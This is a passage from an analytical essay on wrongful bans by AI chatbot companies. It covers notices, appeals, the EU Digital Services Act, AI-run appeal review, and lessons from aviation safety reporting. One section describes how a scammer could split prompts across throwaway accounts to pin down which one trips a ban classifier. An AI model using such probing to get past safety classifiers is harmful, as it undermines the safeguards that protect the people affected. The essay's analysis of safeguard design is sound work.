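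The seriousness of an accusation is a poor reason to skip the review. At least one user banned by Discord's bug said the stated reason was child sexual abuse material. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on the Instagram case, many from people who said Meta had disabled their accounts over child exploitation content they had never posted. Some of them may have been lying, but innocent people lose the most when a company wrongly accuses them of the most serious violations.

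Sometimes a review can't settle the matter because nothing in the conversation proves that the user is a nurse. The company could then restore her account but keep blocking questions about lethal doses until she proves where she works. She still couldn't get the answer she wanted, but she could tell the company that its safeguard was wrong.

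## Explanations and appeals

The nurse can't tell a company that its safeguard was wrong unless she knows which of her questions triggered it, and ban notices often omit that information.

### From notice to outcome

In December 2025, a user tried to verify their identity with OpenAI, and the verification page crashed. Soon afterwards, OpenAI emailed that it had found "activity in your OpenAI account that is not permitted under our policies" and was cutting off access. In the forum post *My OpenAI account is deactivated and help.openai.com does not work* (2025), the user blamed a system error, because they hadn't submitted anything yet. The crash may have had nothing to do with the ban, but the email didn't specify what the prohibited activity was.

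Some notices are more specific. The user who posted *Account Deactivated for "Cyber Abuse"* at least knew the type of violation. In *Appeal of Term violation*, a developer quotes a message from Google that mentioned only a "violation of Terms of Service", and guesses that a third-party tool was to blame. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* states only that the company "may" give details and reasons.

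The appeal procedures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google differ. The Google column describes what happens when Google disables a whole Google Account.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to appeal | A form, after logging in with the banned account | A link in the ban email, or a public form | A button, after signing in |
| Who reviews | The Safeguards team | "Our team" | Google, with a Google reviewer for some second appeals |
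| Time | No deadline, and a warning of delays | "As promptly as possible" | Usually 2 business days |
| Data | Export, with limits for some violations | No export through the appeal process | Download, except after certain violations |

OpenAI asks for account numbers, the dates of any suspected break-in and, if there were unrecognized charges, payment card details. Most of this would help a user whose account was hacked. The nurse would have to put her explanation under "any relevant context or details regarding your usage". Google provides a text box and asks for another email address to reach the user. None of the three companies appears to show users the conversation that led to the ban.

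Actual waiting times vary. *Gemini Access Blocked for “Policy Violation”* describes a developer who expected an answer within two business days and had heard nothing after two weeks. *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning* reports that OpenAI answered a developer in Kazakhstan in less than a day, but with a generic rejection that ruled out further appeals. The developer had answered all of an AI support agent's questions and never learned which rule they had allegedly broken. Both accounts are one-sided, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the ban.

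A successful appeal improves the safeguard only if the reviewer records why the ban was wrong and passes the conversation on to the people who train the classifier. The reason matters because a hacked account, a software bug and a misread medical question need different fixes, and a reviewer who lifts a ban with a warning hasn't found a mistake. Anthropic's Safeguards team handles its appeals, so the information may reach the classifier's trainers easily. OpenAI says its safety teams continuously refine their tools. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not appear to have explained publicly what happens to a classifier after a successful appeal.

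### Why an unexplained ban leads to a poor appeal

If the company doesn't name the rule in the ban notice, nearly everyone who appeals will write some version of "I did nothing wrong". Violators are as likely to write this as innocent users, so it doesn't help the reviewer tell them apart. Suppose that 34% of bans are wrong, as in the earlier example, and that innocent users and violators appeal at the same rate. After reading such an appeal, the reviewer should still think there is a 34% chance that the ban was wrong.

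Now suppose the notice points to the conversation about insulin. The nurse replies that she was preparing a training session on overdoses, and attaches the hospital's protocol. If 60% of innocent users can give an answer this specific, but only 10% of violators can invent one, then by Bayes' rule:

odds that the ban was wrong = (34 ÷ 66) × (60 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.1

That is a probability of about 76%. If the explanation also helps violators make up better stories, so that 30% of them can produce a convincing one, the probability falls to 51%, but the reviewer still learns more than from a bare denial.

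The company also learns which harmless purpose its classifier mistook for a harmful one, and can search for other conversations about overdose training. If the nurse had been left to guess the reason for her ban, she might have apologized for using a VPN. The Antigravity subscriber made this kind of mistake by blaming the wrong tool.

### Experiments on explanations

Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert (2019) analyzed 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that when moderators explained why they had removed a post, its author was less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which suggests that a company could explain millions of decisions cheaply. But the study was observational. Moderators chose when to explain a removal, and may have favored people who seemed willing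 to learn.

In the same year, Jhaver and other colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators removed their posts. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, they report that 37% didn't understand the reason and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to see the removal as fair and to say they would post again.

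J. Nathan Matias (2019) displayed the rules of Reddit's science community at the top of randomly chosen discussions, an experiment described in *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms*. Newcomers' compliance rose by about 8 percentage points, and 70% more of them took part. So clear rules don't necessarily scare people off, at least when people see them before any accusation.

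Explanations may also affect people who merely see them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) compared Reddit users who had seen moderators explain a removal to someone else with similar users who hadn't. The bystanders went on to post more, although matching users on past behavior can't rule out every other difference between them. The result fits Penney's theory that people decide how to act partly by watching what happens to others. Chatbot users rarely see how a company treats anyone else, so an AI company would have to publish examples to get this effect.

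Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several appeal designs in an online experiment, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*. None made participants see the decision as fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, participants disputed the decision but also complained about automation and inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer deciding only whether to restore an account would probably ignore those complaints, though they may be what an engineer needs.

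None of these studies measured whether explanations make appeals more informative. An AI company could test this by telling half of its banned users which rule it applied, and telling the other half both the rule and which conversation led to the ban. It would then count how many appeals in each group revealed a fault in the classifier.

### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act turns explanations and appeals into legal duties for some companies.

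- Under Article 17, a hosting service (one that stores material for its users) must give reasons when it removes content or closes an account over it. It must state the facts it relied on, the rule or law, whether it used automation, and how the user can object. It owes no reasons to people who spread deceptive bulk advertising.
- Article 20 requires online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' material to the public, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months. They may not decide complaints solely by automated means.
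- Article 21 lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified outside body, whose decisions aren't binding.
- Under Article 23, a platform must stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. It has to warn them first and may do this only for a reasonable period.

Under the last rule, a user who abused the complaint form would temporarily lose access to the form but keep their account. OpenAI warns that misuse of its complaints process may "result in action" but does not limit that action to the complaints process, so a nervous user could take the warning as a threat to their account.

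It is unclear how far these duties apply to chatbots. A private conversation with Claude doesn't reach the public, so Articles 20 and 21 may not cover a ban that results from one. They more clearly cover a custom chatbot that a user has published in OpenAI's store. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, its search function, the store, the developer forum and the video generator Sora as services OpenAI reports on, but says that users may challenge only "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. (OpenAI's figures count warnings as suspensions.) Anthropic considers only some aspects of Claude.ai to be within the law's scope.

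Android Authority reports that Google users in the EU can challenge a ban through an outside dispute body. This should help someone who loses access to both YouTube and Gemini, but someone banned only from Gemini may have a weaker claim.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with additional duties, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, and the designation as a search engine doesn't extend them to private chats. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function itself. They add that the designation lets approved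 researchers request data about systemic risks. Researchers might be able to use such requests to study wrongful bans, if the Commission accepts that these bans threaten fundamental rights.

A legal right to complain does little for users if nobody answers them. OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs European users to an AI chat interface, though it also gives a phone number. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used OpenAI's European form to report harmful answers from ChatGPT. It received a reply to only one of its 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone at OpenAI may have read the others, but a user who gets no reply has little reason to send another report.

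### What outside reviewers find

Appeals Centre Europe is a certified dispute body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots. It decided more than 10,200 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Users won 88% of them, but mostly by default, because the platform hadn't sent the content in question. Reviewers saw the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them.

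Users sent in more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, of which over 5,000 were eligible, but platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 cases. The reviewers overturned the bans in 35% of those cases. If platforms sent the content mainly when they had a strong case, the share of wrong bans among all eligible cases could be much higher. The share among all bans could be much lower, since people with good grounds are more likely to file a dispute.

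The process took 65 days on average, so a wrongly suspended user could wait two months for a decision that the platform is free to ignore. Appeals Centre Europe often doesn't find out whether platforms comply, but TikTok told the centre it had carried out a decision in favor of a Romanian user suspended for hate speech.

Even so, the decisions contain information that an individual appeal can't provide. Users can dispute both the removal of their own posts and a platform's refusal to remove someone else's, so the results show both mistaken removals and mistaken refusals.

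| Policy | Removals overturned | Refusals to remove overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted goods | 65 of 100 | 0 of 19 |
| Adult nudity | 111 of 229 | 11 of 18 |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 | 138 of 183 |
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 | 1,006 of 1,433 |

The platforms seem to enforce their rules on restricted goods too strictly, and could probably raise the cutoff for removing posts. For violence and hate speech, they wrongly remove many posts and wrongly leave many up, so they need better classifiers or better-trained reviewers rather than a different cutoff. The data cover disputed cases rather than a random sample, and campaign groups filed many of the hate speech complaints. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly over Slovak posts that automated filters had missed or that platforms hadn't assessed at all. An AI company could learn from a similar table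 of its own appeals and safety reports.

### Whether software can correct software

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant worldwide on Facebook and Instagram and announced that more advanced AI would take on more of its enforcement (Meta, 2026). That month, it flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week after she filed it and told her she couldn't request another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts her case from The New York Times and notes that more than 60,000 users had signed a petition for explanations and human review.

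Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts in September. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots, which couldn't help. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites a CBC report that Meta closed her appeal within minutes and told her only that her account "doesn't follow our rules". She then paid for a subscription that she thought included human support, but it gave her access only to another chatbot.

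Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* states that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. That is hard to reconcile with rejections that arrive within minutes, which many commenters also described to the Oversight Board. A person may glance at each case for a few seconds, or Meta may not count the first review as the final decision, but outsiders can't tell.

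Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts told the Times that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper asked about, so those bans aren't evidence against the new ones.

Even if Roberts is right, a more accurate reviewer can be worse at correcting mistaken bans. Suppose Meta wrongly bans 1,000 people, and all of them appeal. Human reviewers who wrongly uphold 20% of these bans would leave 200 people locked out. An AI reviewer might make fewer mistakes across all appeals, because it is better at recognizing real violators, but still misread the same pictures as the classifier that imposed the bans. If it repeats 60% of the classifier's mistakes, 600 people remain locked out. An appeal that runs the same model on the same evidence may well repeat nearly all of the mistakes. The Oversight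 Board considers such an appeal ineffective for this reason, and recommends letting users give written reasons and prioritizing human review of borderline cases.

New evidence may matter more than whether the reviewer is human. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, and Meta deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted the material, the classifier was right about the images, and a person looking at the same images would also have upheld the ban. Login records could have cleared her, and software can check those. Software could also ask the nurse where she works and check her answer. Meta restored some of the accounts in the Times story after the newspaper asked about them. A newspaper's inquiry is also a kind of new evidence, but few users can provide one.

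Automated appeals can also hide a fault from the company. SmarterArticles quotes a disclosure by Meta that a bug briefly more than doubled its false positives in late 2025. A bug like this should cause a jump in successful appeals, which should alert the engineers. But if the faulty system also decides the appeals, it rejects the additional ones too, and the number of successful appeals barely changes. A company can guard against this by having people recheck a random sample of the appeals its software rejects. It can also submit appeals for accounts it knows to be innocent and count how many the software restores.

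### Explaining a ban without helping attackers

Companies have a good reason to keep explanations short. Suppose a scammer sends thirteen prompts for phishing emails from one account, and one of them triggers a ban. If the notice quotes that prompt, the scammer knows which wording to avoid and can keep using the other twelve. A notice can also warn someone that they are under investigation. If the notice reveals that the company recognized a device or payment card from an earlier ban, the scammer will use a different one next time.

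But silence may not hinder the scammer much. Using free accounts, they can send half of the prompts from a new account, see whether the company bans it, and repeat this with whichever half contains the trigger. Four rounds are enough to find one trigger among thirteen prompts. Users can also compare their experiences, as recipients of OpenAI's warnings about o1 did when several of them identified the phrase "reasoning trace". The nurse has only one account and can't experiment with it, so she may be less able than the scammer to work out the reason for an unexplained ban. Companies can make the scammer's search harder by delaying bans, or by banning people for a pattern of behavior instead of a single prompt. They would lose part of this advantage if they named the prompt in every notice.

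One compromise is to name the rule but not the signal that led to the ban. A scammer who asked for phishing emails learns almost nothing from the word "phishing". OpenAI's "cyber abuse" notices follow this approach, with mixed results. The researcher who took apart his television could guess what the notice referred to, because he had just published his work. The user who asked the forum for a human review could say only that, to the best of their knowledge, they had done nothing malicious. A security professional with 300 conversations about malware wouldn't know which of them the notice referred to either.

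For most violations, the company could therefore also give the date or title of the conversation, while keeping secret the exact phrase, the classifier's score and any links to other accounts. This would let the nurse explain herself. The scammer would also learn which conversation to study, but would still have to work out what in it led to the ban. For bans involving nerve agents or suspected attacks, the company could name only the rule and have a person review every appeal. It should also say whether software or a person made the decision, which helps the user know what to ask for and reveals little about the classifier.

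The Oversight Board also suggests letting users tag an appeal with the exception they think applies, such as news reporting or satire. An AI company could offer tags for clinical work, fiction and security research on one's own devices. Violators could choose these tags too, so a tag wouldn't prove that an exception applies, but the reviewer would know what evidence to look for. If a third of successful appeals carried the clinical tag, the company would also know where to start retraining its classifier.

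Companies could measure how much explanations help attackers. For minor violations, a company could randomly vary how much detail it gives and then compare how often banned people return on new accounts and get past the classifier. No AI company appears to have published such a test, so the size of the risk is still unknown.

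## What aviation learned from protecting people who report their own mistakes

Pilots and air traffic controllers often face the same choice as the tester with the phishing email, because they can't report a fault without admitting that they broke a rule. Aviation regulators have spent half a century trying to get them to report anyway, and some have published the number of reports they received before and after the rules changed.

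### The regulator nobody wrote to

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and flew into a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

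That airline was United. *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA, adds that United had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that such instructions confused its crews. The FAA "didn't know what to do with the information".

In May 1975, the FAA started a program to collect reports of this kind. It promised not to discipline people who reported an incident, or anyone else involved, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. Linda Connell, who later ran the program's successor, told AOPA that no reports arrived in the first six months.

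Pilots had reasons to distrust the FAA. It had collected reports of near-collisions from 1968 to 1971, and some participants believed that it manipulated or left out their data. According to Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, the FAA withdrew immunity from that program after about a year, and so few reports came in afterwards that it gave up. (This account relies on testimony from people who wanted to keep immunity in the later program, and it gives no figures.)

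The pilots' union insisted that the FAA not receive the reports, so the FAA turned to NASA, which was already studying human error in aviation and had no power to punish pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976. The system received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

The FAA had already offered broad immunity in 1975, so immunity alone can't explain the jump in reports. Having NASA receive the reports probably made a big difference. But most aviation organizations had opposed the first program, while the main ones recommended the second to their members. Many pilots may have followed their union's advice without thinking much about NASA.

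### How NASA handles a report

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report it to NASA on a form with a strip at the top for the pilot's name and address. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the accident investigators, with the name attached. NASA doesn't screen reports for ordinary violations of the flying rules.

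An analyst who needs more detail can phone the pilot, which would be impossible if the report had arrived anonymously. In 1979, about 16% of reports required a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those pilots. NASA then returns the strip to the pilot as a receipt, removes any other identifying details from the report (airports become "ZZZ") and destroys the original. The FAA sees only the anonymous version, so it doesn't learn who filed the report unless the pilot shows it the receipt.

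One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet, and he had to ask at least three times before he learned that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800. The rules made him responsible for avoiding the mountains, so an inspector looking only at this flight might have blamed him. But NASA had received a similar report from another pilot. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed the procedure.

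Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two kinds of protection for people who report. Under use immunity, the FAA can't use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish the pilot. Under transactional immunity, the pilot escapes the penalty even if the FAA learns about the mistake from another source, such as a controller. Reynard, who directed the ASRS, thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

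In the formula b > qL, use immunity brings q, the extra risk of a penalty from reporting, close to zero. Transactional immunity makes q negative. If a pilot thinks there is a 2% chance that the FAA will discover the mistake and suspend their license, filing a report removes that risk, so even a pilot who doesn't care about anyone else's safety has a reason to report.

### The dispute over immunity in 1979

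The designers of the ASRS expected about 2,000 reports a year. It received 16,000 in just under three years, or more than 5,000 a year. At the time, one report protected everyone involved in an incident. The FAA had 45 days to ask NASA whether anyone had reported it, and if someone had, the FAA normally dropped the case.

In March 1979, the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this "blanket immunity". Reports would stay confidential, but the FAA would punish any violation it learned about from another source. As Eisenbraun recounts, Bond told Congress that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had blocked another 116, about a quarter of the total. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. He also complained that at least one airline had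 given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

Bond didn't think it would matter much if the reports stopped coming. His regional directors had all told him that the ASRS provided no significant data they didn't already have. Many of its reports were also nearly a year old by the time the FAA received them, and nobody had verified them.

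John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed the 116 cases. In about 28% of them, the FAA had failed or been unable to ask NASA within 45 days. In another 40%, the FAA's own inspectors had noted faults in the agency's equipment or procedures. That leaves about 37 cases in two years, although pilots in the other cases may have broken rules too.

NASA's staff also examined about 3,300 of the FAA's inquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for only 175. In 21 of those cases, the immunity didn't apply, for example because the violation was deliberate. The FAA could have acted on these, but its employees apparently didn't know the rules.

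Bond's opponents admitted that some pilots abused the system but thought the information was worth it. An airline that hands out blank forms may also get pilots to report mistakes they would otherwise have kept quiet about. NASA encloses two blank forms when it returns a pilot's receipt.

Some of the opposition came from a misunderstanding. John O'Donnell, the president of the pilots' union, warned that nobody would give the FAA details that it could use to build a case against them. Under Bond's plan, the FAA still couldn't have seen or used the reports, but a pilot who believed O'Donnell would not have reported anyway.

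Bond withdrew his plan after a congressional hearing and negotiated a compromise with the advisory group that represented pilots, controllers and airlines. It took effect in July 1979, and most of it still applies:

- The immunity covers only the person who files the report. That person has to prove that they filed it within 10 days.
- The FAA continues its investigation and may record a violation, but it doesn't impose a fine or suspend the person's license.
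- The violation must be inadvertent. It must not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person is unfit to fly.
- The FAA must not have found the person in violation before. This originally covered everything since the program began in 1975, but now covers only the previous five years.
- The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. It had promised this before, and the compromise made it a regulation.

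A recorded violation therefore works like a strike that expires after five years. But a pilot with a strike still has use immunity, so reporting another mistake doesn't put them at greater risk, as it would a chatbot user on their last strike.

### Reports after the compromise

Reynard believes the 1979 changes probably saved the ASRS, because the FAA would otherwise have eventually ended both the broader immunity and the program. Reporting has grown enormously since then.

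| Period | Reports received |
|---|---|
| 1976–1979 | Over 5,000 a year |
| Around 1997 | About 32,000 a year |
| 2014 | 90,100 |
| 2019 | 107,879 |
| 2020 | 65,656 |
| 2023 | 106,087 |
| February 2026 | 8,846 in one month |

The figure for the 1990s comes from *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). In April 2026, NASA said it usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and had received over 2.3 million since 1976.

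So narrower immunity clearly didn't destroy the system, but it may still have discouraged some people from reporting. The growth in reports may also have other causes. People now file online, and some airlines pass on reports from their own safety programs. The amount of flying also matters, as the drop in reports during the pandemic year of 2020 suggests.

The compromise may have inflated the number of reports. If two pilots made a mistake together in 1978, one report protected them both. From July 1979, each pilot had to file their own, so NASA could receive two reports about the same incident. Eisenbraun expected this to keep the total up even if people with an earlier violation stopped reporting. A better test would compare how many separate incidents people reported just before and just after July 1979, but NASA's published chart of monthly reports begins in 1981.

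Reports don't seem to have become vaguer, at least at first. After the change, analysts had to phone the senders of 15–17% of reports, about the same share as before. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports don't involve a violation, so many people report without needing immunity.

The number of reports about a hazard is also a poor guide to how common the hazard is. The FAA warns against using the data to measure trends, because people report only some incidents and nobody checks most of their accounts. Chatbot users' reports have the same limits, so they can't replace a random audit.

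### Denmark and the Netherlands

At about the same time, Denmark began protecting people who reported their mistakes and the Netherlands prosecuted three air traffic controllers.

| | Denmark | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A 2001 law protected people who reported, and made reporting mandatory | Prosecutors charged three controllers in 2000 over a 1998 incident |
| Effect on reports | Pilots' reports rose by over 75% in two years | Controllers' reports fell by about half |
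| Main reason for doubt | Keeping quiet became illegal | Two Dutch airlines saw no fall after similar investigations |

In 1997, freedom of information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*. Fear of sanctions also kept people from reporting cases in which aircraft came too close together.

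Under Denmark's 2001 law, pilots, controllers and some others must report safety incidents or risk a fine. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that they can't be punished for a mistake they report within 72 hours, unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Revealing a reporter's identity without permission is an offense.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) credits all three features of the law for the rise in reports. The threat of a fine could explain some or even all of the increase. The ASRS shows that a voluntary system can also attract many reports, but it doesn't show how many Denmark would have received without the fine.

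The rise may also have been a recovery from an earlier fall. If pilots' reports were still at half their 1996 level when the law took effect, a 75% increase would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 level. The earlier fall is still informative because it followed a loss of confidentiality rather than a harsher penalty. The recovery lasted, with the authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaging about 3,700 a year over the first five years.

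The Danish authority learned from the reports that private aircraft were straying onto runways, mostly at a single airport with a complicated layout. It ran a safety campaign in the autumn of 2002. Reported cases rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may first have made pilots more willing to report and then made them more careful, but the fall could also mean that they got tired of filling in forms.

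The Dutch case began on 10 December 1998, when a controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for takeoff in fog while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The pilots saw the 747 in time and stopped. SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* describes several problems in the control tower, including ambiguous buttons on a new panel and the lack of a radar screen for an assistant. An internal investigation produced 23 recommendations, all about the system rather than the individuals.

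Prosecutors nevertheless charged the controller, who was a trainee, along with the trainee's coach and the assistant. In 2001, a court fined the trainee and the coach about $450 each and acquitted the assistant. In 2002, an appeal court found all three guilty but imposed no penalty.

According to the Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *Report on the Aviation Symposium* (2024), the number of serious incidents that Dutch air traffic control reported about itself roughly halved. Its safety manager summed up the controllers' attitude as "I'm not stupid, I'm not going to write myself a ticket." The small fines and the final verdict suggest that a prosecution can frighten people even when the penalty is light, although controllers who kept quiet in 2001 didn't know that the case would end without a penalty. A chatbot user might similarly dread a formal accusation of "cyber abuse" even if it led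 to only a one-week suspension.

*What is the Relationship between the increased use of the Penal Code* (Houtman, 2009) found less effect on pilots than on controllers. Houtman, a former aviation police officer who had moved to Dutch air traffic control, asked two Dutch airlines about the period after their own accidents. Both accidents led to judicial investigations, and one led to a prosecution. Neither airline had noticed a fall in reports, though one had been running a campaign to encourage reporting, which could have hidden a fall. Houtman suggests that controllers reacted more strongly because they talk to many colleagues during a shift, while a pilot spends the whole shift with the same colleague. That would fit Penney's theory of conformity.

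Houtman also interviewed people in aviation about why they stay silent. They admitted not reporting everything, even when the law required it, and seldom gave fear of prosecution as their first reason. Shame and the effort of reporting also played a part.

The Dutch case is famous partly because it is so rare. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organization, calls it one of the only reported cases in which figures show a prosecution harming reporting. A European official quoted in a Flight International editorial had seen no similar fall elsewhere in Europe at the time. Both countries' figures come mainly from organizations that wanted more protection for people who report.

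### Just culture

Denmark and the Netherlands both adopted a version of what the aviation industry calls just culture. People are punished for gross negligence and deliberate violations, but not for conduct that is reasonable given their training and experience. Dutch prosecutors now generally don't bring charges over honest mistakes. They discuss borderline cases with the industry four times a year, and LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation, itself reports serious incidents to them. By 2024, they hadn't started a case in commercial aviation for more than ten years.

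Astrid Nienhuis, the prosecutor in the Schiphol case, still defends the prosecution. She argues that air traffic control was trying to keep the police and the courts out, and that the prosecution laid the groundwork for just culture by forcing air traffic control to take responsibility. Some pressure may have been necessary, because an organization that no one else investigates can protect its staff from deserved penalties as well as undeserved ones.

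Just culture leaves open who decides what counts as gross negligence. Rudy Pont, a Belgian pilot, gives the example of a Japanese pilot who nearly turned a passenger plane upside down by pressing the wrong button, which looked very much like the one that unlocks the cockpit door. The mistake sounds grossly negligent to anyone who doesn't know how similar the buttons looked.

Punishment can also make reports less useful without making them rarer. *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007) describes a two-year study of an unnamed organization with 400 people in safety-critical jobs. At first, they had to report their mistakes to their managers and were often reprimanded. They confessed readily but told the managers as little as possible because they wanted to get it over with. One person admitted not telling the truth about an incident and said the manager had encouraged this by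 assuming a simple cause.

The organization then let people report confidentially to colleagues who understood the work. People filed more reports, and the reports became more detailed. When the researchers asked why, people mostly said they could now make a difference, rather than that they no longer feared punishment. The study covers one organization that changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of confidentiality from that of having a competent listener.

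### What an AI company could copy

An AI company could have a team that reads users' reports, can't ban anyone and passes on names only in cases such as a suspected attack. Denmark's air traffic control service, Naviair, has a similar separation within a single organization. Reports go into a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open, and the investigators give management a name only in cases of incompetence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

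The company could also let an outside organization take NASA's role. The tester would send the organization all thirteen prompts and answer its questions. The organization would remove the tester's name, describe the fault to the company's engineers and send the tester a dated receipt.

Removing the name protects a chatbot user less than it protects a pilot, because the company can search its logs for the prompts in the report. The outside organization could reproduce the fault from its own account and send the company that conversation instead of the user's. The company would also have to promise not to use the report to look for the original user, much as the FAA promises not to use information derived from a report.

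Even then, an automated classifier might flag the tester's conversation independently of the report. Use immunity doesn't cover this, so transactional immunity may matter more for chatbot users than Reynard thought it did for pilots. With transactional immunity, a banned tester could show the receipt, and the company would record a violation but restore the account.

Replying to people who file reports is the easiest aviation practice for AI companies to copy. NASA sends each person a receipt, a letter of thanks and its latest safety newsletter, usually within days. The campaigners who sent OpenAI 20 reports about harmful answers got one reply.

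### Where the comparison breaks down

The American rules wouldn't protect the tester, because they excuse only inadvertent violations and the tester asked for a phishing email thirteen times on purpose. A pilot who deliberately flew into closed airspace to prove that controllers would miss the plane could lose their license even after reporting the flight. The aviation model suits the nurse, or the student whose chemistry homework produced instructions for a poison gas. People who break a rule on purpose to find a fault need a different promise, such as a safe harbor for research.

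Each pilot also has a single license, in their own name, that takes years of training to earn. The FAA can therefore limit immunity to people with no recorded violation in the past five years. A scammer with 1,000 chatbot accounts would have a clean record on nearly all of them. An AI company could restrict immunity to users who verify their identity, but some of the people with the most to report might not want to identify themselves.

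Hardly any pilots want the system to fail, because they would be on board, but some chatbot users do want safeguards to fail. They might file reports to protect themselves from punishment while looking for a jailbreak to sell. NASA can also publish a report about a confusing chart for every pilot to read, but an AI company that published a working jailbreak would be giving it to attackers.

Staying silent is also riskier in aviation. If a pilot flies at the wrong altitude, a controller may notice, and the pilot then needs a receipt for a filed report to avoid a penalty. Houtman found that pilots and controllers tend to report the incidents that recording equipment would reveal anyway. When a user jailbreaks a model, only the company's classifiers could detect it, and the jailbreak worked partly because the safeguards missed it. The user may reasonably conclude that nobody will ever find out,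 which would make immunity worth little to them.

Reading the reports also takes a lot of staff time. In 2017, the ASRS received 94,302 reports and had a staff of about 28, some of them part-time, or roughly 3,400 reports per person. If 100 million people use a chatbot and 1% of them file a report each year, the company would need about 300 people to match that ratio. Software could filter out duplicates and spam, but a larger share of the reports would probably be useless, because chatbot users generally lack the professional training that pilots have.

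The FAA doesn't sell aircraft, and its promise not to use the reports against pilots is a federal regulation. An AI company would receive complaints about its own product, from people it can ban, under rules it wrote and can usually change.

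## Whistleblower protection and the gap for users

Employers can punish employees who report on them, just as AI companies can punish users who complain. Legislators have tried to protect such employees for decades, and some of the newest laws cover reports about AI. Hardly any of this protection extends to customers.

Whistleblowers can benefit from anonymity, a ban on retaliation, or rewards, which change different parts of the formula b > qL. Anonymity hides who filed a report, which lowers q, the extra risk of a penalty. A ban on retaliation lowers the loss, L, if a court can later restore what the person lost, and it may also lower q by deterring the company. Rewards raise the benefit, b. The tester with the phishing email expected to lose 200 by reporting, for a benefit of 5. If one report in 20 earned a reward, the reward would have to exceed 3,900 for the tester to report.

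### What fear does to reporting

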